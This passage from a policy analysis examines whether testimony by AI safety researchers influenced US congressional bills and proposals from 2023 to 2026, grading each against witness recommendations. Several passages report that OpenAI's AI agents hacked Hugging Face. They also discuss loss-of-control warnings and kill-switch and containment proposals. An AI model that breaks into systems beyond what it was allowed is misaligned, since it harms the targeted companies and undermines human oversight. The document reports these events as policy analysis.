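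The sponsors gave more ordinary reasons. In a press release from his office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Senator Hawley said the technology's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported". Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, and listed threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither credited a witness or mentioned loss of control. However, politicians write press releases for voters, and the bill twice refers to existential threats or risks to humanity.

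Americans for Responsible Innovation, which later sent Morgan Plummer to testify, addressed such risks more directly when it endorsed the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, says in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that Congress needs to get serious about oversight if AI can "supersede human intelligence".

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, wants light regulation. In June 2026, the wtfvote.us page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no action since that referral. Roll Call reports that Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support the bill at the hearing on 30 September 2026. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

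### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, eight months after Saunders asked Congress to protect whistleblowers. The bill would bar employers from punishing people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

The bill's definition of a security vulnerability covers any lapse that could let someone obtain advanced AI technology "by theft or other means". This is close to Saunders's Senate testimony that, for long periods, weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. A general whistleblower bill would have had no particular reason to single out theft.

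Saunders's testimony fits the clause well, but the sponsors could have written it without him. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had complained publicly about the company's security in June 2024. The definition also lists foreign entities among the possible thieves, and members of Congress were already worried about China stealing American technology.

Under the bill, an AI violation includes a breach of federal law or a failure to deal properly with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second part matters for catastrophic risk because few laws forbid companies from building a dangerous model. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin) explains that employees wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law, as long as they acted in good faith. The bill also covers former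 employees and independent contractors.

Saunders and others had already argued in a June 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were too weak because they focus on illegal acts. This part of the bill therefore matches the letter at least as well as it does the hearing.

Besides Grassley, the original sponsors were Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Hawley and Brian Schatz. Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Hawley had each taken part in at least one hearing in the "Oversight of A.I." series. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing where Saunders testified, wasn't an original sponsor.

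Grassley said that too many people in AI felt unable to speak up, and that whistleblowers could help Congress keep pace with the industry. Senator Coons's office (2025) published a supporting statement from Carson, who said employees have "firsthand knowledge" of practices that may endanger the public. Saunders's testimony was an example of such knowledge, but almost anyone who supports whistleblowers makes Carson's argument.

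The bill went to the Senate health, education, labour and pensions committee. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it as in committee, with no hearing linked to it.

### Hawley's liability bill

Hawley described his liability bill in the Washington Post on 29 September 2026, a day before the hearing with Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced it as the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The hearing can't have caused the first announcement, but the two announcements can be compared to see whether the plan changed after the witnesses spoke.

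The second column below is based on MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, which summarises the article in the Post. The third is based on MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A dash means the summary or the main recommendations don't cover the point.

| Point | Hawley's article, 29 September | Bill, 1 October | Witnesses, 30 September |
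|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Liable for reckless design; criminal charges if they know an agent can commit crimes and don't create reasonable safeguards | Civil and criminal liability if they lack reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack | Ohm: strict liability for severe harm, and a right to sue over cyberattacks by agents |
| Users | Liable for reckless deployment; criminal liability for knowingly letting an agent commit crimes | Liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Ohm: the right to sue should cover deployers too |
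| Attorneys general | – | Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offenders | – |
| Incident reporting and outside evaluation | – | – | Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo |

The article already contained nearly all of the bill. The main additions are the attorneys general's powers and the words "had reason to know", which would let a court hold a developer liable for a danger it should have noticed. Paul Ohm, the law professor on the panel, could have suggested these additions when he filed his written testimony. Murphy may also have asked for them in return for his support, or Hawley may have left them out of the article because it was short. Even if Ohm influenced the wording, he wasn't a safety-affiliated witness.

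The bill doesn't include strict liability, which was Ohm's main advice. Krishnan describes Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability" at the hearing, but the bill's announced terms require recklessness or a lack of reasonable safeguards.

Reports also differ about enforcement and about whether the senators had introduced the bill. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, writes that federal and state attorneys general could prosecute offenders, whereas MeriTalk describes lawsuits to block them. MeriTalk's version is more plausible, since states don't normally prosecute federal crimes. On 1 October, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced the bill, as did MeriTalk's headline, but MeriTalk's opening sentence and Dickinson Wright's article mention only an announcement.

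Hawley had been working on liability for at least a year. In September 2025 he and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue over the harm they cause. The Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, connects the bill with protecting children online. In 2026 Hawley again argued that an AI agent is "a product". The new element was hacking. Ohm told the hearing that the need to prove intent is an obstacle in hacking cases, and Dickinson Wright also explains this.

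Hawley also didn't endorse the safety witnesses' main concern, that AI might threaten humanity's existence. At the hearing he said he didn't know whether it did, and complained that companies talked about the end of the world while avoiding blame for the damage they caused. His bill would punish some of the conduct that worried Painter and Hobbhahn, but it wouldn't give outsiders the information or access the two had asked for.

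Safety researchers could have influenced the bill without testifying, and a test based only on testimony would miss any such influence. Hawley had cited METR and Redwood Research's review in his letter to OpenAI, so he knew their findings before he announced his plan.

### The FRONTIER Act and the proposals of November 2026

The FRONTIER Act came out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The introduced version would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Amodei, Bengio and Russell had wanted incident reporting and independent testing three years earlier.

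The draft also authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for the government. Amodei had asked Congress to pay for testing led by NIST, the centre's parent agency, but by 2026 the centre existed and lacked only Congress's formal authorisation.

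Neither FedScoop nor Saxena quotes a sponsor who credits testimony. The bill more likely drew on state laws, because California, New York and Illinois already had safety rules for frontier models and the bill would make those rules federal. Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat from California, noted that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. When both groups want the same clause, its presence in a bill doesn't show which group influenced the sponsors.

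The September 2026 hearing could not have influenced the original bill, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack, but he also made his proposal before the hearing.

Trahan's revisions are more relevant because she outlined them on 19 November, seven weeks after the hearing. She would keep stronger state laws, expand incident reporting and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Kokotajlo had asked for information that would let outsiders measure how much AI was speeding up its own development.

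That is the closest resemblance between the September testimony and a later House proposal. But Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Trahan could have learned about the subject elsewhere, since Anthropic had already published figures on how much of its research Claude was leading. Her outline, as reported, also omits his most distinctive proposal, a limit on the computing power companies use to automate AI research. Trahan had not published the full text by 25 November. If it requires companies to disclose what share of their computing power goes to safety research, that would be much better evidence that his testimony influenced her, because Kokotajlo asked for exactly that.

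Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, also still an outline, revives some of the witnesses' 2023 recommendations. AI companies would need federal charters, renewable every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Bengio and Russell had wanted licences. Russell had also wanted a compulsory shutdown mechanism, although he expected the provider to operate it. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's plan to ban superintelligence goes further than any of the witnesses' main proposals.

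### Grading the documents

The grades below are based on the tests of wording and credit. A document is graded "credited" if it or its sponsors name a safety-affiliated witness as a source, "specific match" if it contains an unusual detail from the testimony, "general resemblance" if it shares a common idea with the testimony, and "no trace" if it contains none of the witnesses' main recommendations. The letter, the roadmap and the task force report were graded on their recommendations, so a reference to a witness in a document's notes would raise its grade.

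| Document | Grade | Closest link to safety testimony | Other likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | General resemblance | Registration of models and incident reporting | The May 2023 hearing; Microsoft |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King letter, April 2024 | General resemblance | Amodei on biological weapons | Biden's executive order |
| Senate working group roadmap, May 2024 | General resemblance | Testing, and the likelihood of artificial general intelligence | The AI Insight Forums |
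| House task force report, December 2024 | No trace | Disagrees with Amodei and Bengio about open models | – |
| Steering committee in the fiscal 2026 defence law | General resemblance | Beall on preparing for more capable AI | Routine Pentagon planning |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, May 2025 | Specific match in one clause | Saunders on stealing models | The 2024 open letter; other former employees |
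| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Specific match in one clause | Amodei on testers' expertise | Blumenthal's private talk with him |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | General resemblance | Incident reporting and independent review | State laws; AI companies |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, October 2026 | No trace | – | Hawley's earlier liability bill; the Hugging Face attack |
| Trahan's revisions, November 2026 | General resemblance | Kokotajlo on automated AI research | Anthropic's published figures |
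| National AI Charter Act outline, November 2026 | General resemblance | Licences and emergency shutdowns | The earlier debate on licensing |

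## Other explanations for what Congress did

Members of Congress would probably have heard warnings of an AI catastrophe even if no safety-affiliated witness had testified. Researchers and the heads of the main AI companies gave similar warnings at closed forums, private briefings and public events. The biggest burst of proposals came in September 2026, after AI agents carried out a hack and a researcher resigned. Most of those proposals came before three safety witnesses testified to the Senate on September 30.

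These other causes have to explain why Congress produced letters, investigations and bills but, by early December 2026, still hadn't agreed on a law to oversee AI models.

### Private forums and briefings

When Chuck Schumer announced his plans for AI legislation in June 2023, he argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" wasn't enough. He and Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young then held nine private AI Insight Forums between September and December. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the guests, who filled 165 seats, about three and a half times as many as witnesses filled at the twelve hearings in the sample.

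Only four of those seats clearly went to people who meet the narrow definition of a safety-affiliated witness. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, attended the second forum. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attended the eighth. That is about 2% of the seats, compared with 15% at the hearings.

More than 65 senators came to the first forum. Thirteen of its 22 guests were technology chief executives, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*, and senators could submit written questions but not question the guests directly. Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley objected to giving executives this kind of access.

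The best evidence that the forums influenced policy is a spending figure raised at the first one. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer recalled that one participant had asked for $32 billion for "transformational innovation", and eight months later the working group's roadmap recommended spending at least that much. Nothing in the roadmap matches the safety witnesses' testimony as closely. But the participant may have been repeating a figure already in circulation. The request was also for money to develop AI, so it doesn't explain how senators learned about catastrophic risk.

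The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, was the closest thing to a private safety hearing. Its subject was long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios", and its 17 guests included people from Anthropic, OpenAI, investment firms, labour and civil society. Schumer began by asking each guest for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI ending in catastrophe. Bourgon's was in double digits. Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He told Miller that the guests who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. This is one participant's account, and people paid to work on AI risk also have an interest in the answer.

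In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) cited the open letter calling for a six-month pause and didn't mention any hearing. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) concluded that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was "key to decreasing existential risk", and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. So the Senate's leader adopted an important part of the safety researchers' case at a meeting no committee had called. This doesn't clearly show what would have happened without hearings, because Bengio and Russell had testified to a Senate subcommittee less than five months earlier. However, they were already prominent enough that Schumer might have invited them even if they hadn't testified.

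Only six senators attended any of the forum, the four hosts plus Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla. Five others had heard Bengio and Russell in July, so eleven of the Senate's 100 members attended at least one of the two events.

Private access may also have worked against the safety witnesses' proposals. Bengio and Russell had publicly recommended licences and an agency three months before the second forum. In VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*, a guest at that forum recalls that someone proposed a new agency to license AI and met "some pretty firm and persuasive objections". There is no transcript, so outsiders can't tell how senators reacted.

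Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked Schumer in June 2023 to open his meetings to the public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that secrecy helped stop AI legislation by leaving the press and public with little understanding of the proposals or of the need to act. This seems too strong, because Richard Blumenthal held six public AI hearings in the same Congress and those led to no law either. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations.

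Their complaint about the missing record is harder to answer. Nobody can compare most of what guests told senators at the forums with what happened later, as anyone can with Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony. In VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*, Todd Young defended the forums by saying that committees would stay "in the driver's seat" on legislation. That answers the worry that the forums would replace committees, but not the worry about secrecy.

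The same problem arose with the private briefing that Bernie Sanders held on 16 September 2026. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI. Because it was a briefing, there was no transcript or sworn testimony, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) quotes Hinton telling reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set safeguards.

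Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to NBC, as cited in SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). The briefing therefore had little chance of winning over the party that controlled the Senate. Kennedy needed little persuading, since he was trying to rush through a bill to keep AI agents under human control. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked the bill by refusing unanimous consent, which it needed to skip the usual procedure.

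### Panels, roundtables and rallies

Members can also hear from safety researchers in public without holding a hearing. On 29 April 2026 Sanders hosted and livestreamed a panel at the Capitol with Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger, and two Chinese specialists, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who joined online. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), all four agreed that Hinton wasn't exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Xue also called the idea of a race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative", a view that senators seldom hear directly from Chinese experts.

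Sanders complained at the event that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the danger. The complaint is unfair if taken literally, because Bengio and Russell had discussed it with senators at least twice in 2023. But it suggests that those sessions made little impression on a senator who cared about the subject.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat, unveiled a bill on 23 September that would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill fits Tegmark's statement to the April panel that companies were openly trying to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it. This is the best example of safety researchers reaching a bill's sponsor without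 a hearing. But Sanders chose a panel that agreed with him, so the event may have reflected his views more than it shaped them.

The House Oversight Committee's roundtable on 16 April had a wider range of opinion. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes how a discussion about American power turned to human extinction. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill people but the government should seriously fund safety research.

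Many members at the roundtable were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted access to because of its hacking ability. The company's announcement had therefore raised some of the concern that a safety witness might have raised. The roundtable wasn't fully separate from the hearings, though, because its guests included Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had testified to another House committee the previous June.

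A later event showed that people alarmed by AI can still disagree about what to do. On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both spoke at an assembly that the Future of Life Institute organised for nearly 300 people in Washington. According to WVIA's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Sanders hopes for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. It's hard to see what bill they could both support.

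### The hack and the resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and accused both of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. His post went viral. The order of events in those weeks can rule out some explanations for what Congress did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
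| Late July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face |
| August | METR and Redwood Research publish their review |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Members announce a series of AI proposals; Hawley and Blumenthal write to OpenAI |
| 16 September | Hinton briefs members privately |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |
| 30 September | Three safety-affiliated witnesses testify to Hawley's subcommittee |

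Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, lists the proposals of 9 September. Democrat Ro Khanna wanted a federal agency and "kill switches" for dangerous systems, Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress on AI, and Democrat Chris Van Hollen wanted urgent talks with China. A week later, a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). The members can't have taken the phrase "warning shots" from Marius Hobbhahn's testimony, because he used it at Hawley's hearing two weeks after they did.

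The effects of the hack and the resignation are harder to separate. Hawley and Van Hollen asked OpenAI about the hack, while Sanders cited Coxon's post in the invitation to his briefing, according to Axios. The hack had been public for about six weeks before the burst, which suggests that Coxon's post affected the timing. But Congress is usually away for much of August, and the detailed review of the hack didn't appear until late that month. Coxon's warning might also have attracted less attention if AI agents hadn't just broken into a company.

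For at least one bill, the hack is the better explanation. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in response to it. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, pause or shut down dangerous systems. In Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, Lieu describes the incident as evidence of how quickly an imagined risk can become real. A sponsor's explanation is good evidence, though politicians tend to connect their bills to whatever is in the news. The hack explains the bill's timing better than its content, because Russell had already asked senators for mandatory shutdown mechanisms in 2023.

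Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, gave the Wall Street Journal a different explanation for the burst of activity in Congress: "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher." But researchers had been testifying since 2023. William Saunders, who, like Coxon, had left OpenAI, gave senators a similar warning in September 2024.

But Silverman said "most politicians", and he may be right about that. Only five senators, out of 535 members of Congress, were at the July 2023 hearing. Others could have read the transcript or heard about it from staff in the three years since, but probably few did. His remark is one adviser's impression, so it can't establish what members had heard before.

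Coxon wasn't on Hawley's panel, but he testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. Dugan, a Wall Street Journal reporter, quotes him as saying that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just testified to the Senate, joined remotely, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google sent representatives. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, but that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. The council was considering whistleblower protections and a city-run kill switch, which Menin thought could serve as a national model. The hearing came too late to explain September's proposals in Congress, but it shows that safety researchers could also testify to other legislatures.

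The Republican senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had acted alone or had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own, and the story contains no evidence of coordination. Still, the same people may be behind testimony, briefings and rallies, and if so it would make less sense to treat these as entirely separate causes. Tegmark, for example, spoke at Sanders's April panel and his September briefing, and Tegmark's institute organised the assembly.

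Public concern about AI had also been growing for years. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the hack. In the November exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question combined fear of AI with annoyance about data centres, so it doesn't measure how many voters were worried about catastrophe.

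The alarm wasn't enough to get a law through. In mid-September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but the House went into recess anyway. Johnson thought companies should police safety themselves, and said rushing to regulate would lose the race to China.

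### Company leaders who gave the same warnings

In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year Elon Musk, who has since led the AI developer xAI, told Fox News that AI could cause "civilization destruction". In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four, according to the Associated Press. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI went further and called for slower development.

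Sanders gave these admissions as the reason for his bill. Companies' leaders "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology", he said in a statement quoted by Scripps News. No sponsor of the bills and frameworks graded in the previous section appears to have credited a safety-affiliated witness so directly. An admission from someone who profits from AI is also more persuasive to a politician than a critic's warning, because it seems to go against the speaker's interest.

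Company warnings can't explain the timing of the September burst by themselves, because executives had been giving them for more than three years. The warnings also weren't independent of the safety researchers' work, since hundreds of researchers signed the 2023 statement along with the executives.

The remedies the executives supported also didn't match their warnings. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI and other companies publicly welcomed sensible rules but sometimes warned privately against steps they considered burdensome. In September six technology chiefs signed an accord with President Trump that relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. A member who heard only from executives could have accepted that AI might destroy civilisation and still concluded, as Johnson did, that the companies should police themselves.

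Without the safety witnesses, Congress would still have heard about the danger from company leaders. The biggest difference is probably that it would have heard less from people who wanted independent access to the companies or compulsory withdrawal of unsafe systems.

### The case that hearings still mattered

The best evidence that the hearings had an effect comes from June 2025, more than a year before the hack, when Beall testified to the House committee on competition with China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, telling him that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is among the largest existential threats. She then asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of such a system. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the session had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

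Tokuda named the witness and repeated his main claim, and Johnson suggested that some of his colleagues had reacted strongly. These remarks came on the same day as the testimony, so they can't show a lasting effect. Still, none of the Senate examples is as good evidence that a witness from outside the AI companies had an effect.

At that hearing, Moran asked about the risks of automating AI research, and a year later he co-sponsored the kill-switch bill with Lieu. He may have learned something from the witnesses that made him quicker to act after the hack. He may also have already been interested before the hearing, since few members ask about automated research without some preparation.

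Hearings could also have given staff proposals to use later. After agents broke into Hugging Face, a congressional aide looking for a remedy could have found shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting and outside audits in testimony from 2023. But staff could have found the same ideas in company documents or state laws, and nobody has shown that they consulted the transcripts. This explanation is most plausible for details that witnesses put in writing, such as Russell's withdrawal rule, but the bills examined in the previous section omit that rule.

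A hearing can also make a witness easier to find. Beall was invited to the April 2026 roundtable ten months after he testified, and Bengio and Russell joined Schumer's forum less than five months after their testimony. But Bengio and Russell were famous scientists, and Beall was a former Pentagon official who worked in government affairs, so all three could probably have been invited without testifying.

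### Did chairs invite people who already agreed with them?

Witnesses might have seemed influential because chairs picked people who would support what the chairs already planned to do. Hawley's panel is the strongest example. He had already announced his liability bill, so removing the witnesses would have changed the hearing more than the bill.

This explanation fits the China committee's 2025 hearing less well. The hearing's title was about American leadership in AI, and a chair who wanted only to promote that could have filled the panel with defence specialists. But Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, was already working on a bill called the AGI Safety Act and may have asked for Beall. That would explain how Beall got his seat, but not why Tokuda and Johnson responded as they did.

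Amy Klobuchar's bill is harder to explain by selection. In July 2023 she asked Amodei's panel about fake political adverts, but by September 2026 she was drafting a bill on AI-enabled nuclear and biological threats, under which developers would test models alongside government experts. Cruz, whose AI panel had consisted entirely of executives, hoped to reach an agreement with her and said of the danger, "This is scary stuff." The three-year gap makes the recent incidents and warnings a likelier trigger for both senators, though Amodei's testimony may have given Klobuchar some of the ideas for her bill.

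### Did talk of catastrophe displace present harms?

Some critics think that warnings of catastrophe had a bad effect. Congress has limited time, so time spent discussing extinction might leave less for biased lending software or workplace surveillance. At Schumer's eighth forum, according to Miller, guests debated whether human-level AI should be the main doomsday concern. Okezue Bell, president of the youth technology group Fidutam, reported that many thought tackling discrimination and disinformation now would also help prevent larger disasters later.

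Two other criticisms sound similar but differ on the cause. The Daily Beast complained in 2023 that Congress was neglecting algorithms that reject Black applicants for home loans or recommend harsher sentences. It blamed a fixation on chatbots and image generators, and the companies' dominance of the guest list. Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, warned policymakers about "grandiose, uncertain claims". She mainly doubted the evidence for catastrophe, rather than arguing that other harms deserved the time.

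Klobuchar's election bills had stalled long before September 2026, and a senator can work on both election deepfakes and biological weapons, so her shift from the first to the second does not necessarily mean that one displaced the other. Hickok and Rotenberg list several other failed bills on present harms, covering political advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data. They blame part of the failure on closed meetings, not talk of extinction.

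How Congress divided its time also gives the criticism little support. Only one of Schumer's nine forums was mainly about catastrophic risk, while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In the sample of hearings, industry held more than twice as many seats as safety-affiliated and civil rights witnesses combined, so companies took far more of the seats that either group might have wanted than the other group did.

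Bills on present harms have also moved further. Hawley's bill to protect children from chatbots won a unanimous committee vote in 2026, and in the week of Hinton's briefing the House had scheduled a vote on shielding households from the energy costs of data centres. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that members plan for 2027. Of its four newest entries on 1 December, two were about Nvidia's dealings with China, one was about Google's treatment of schools and one was about the Department of Homeland Security's surveillance contractors.
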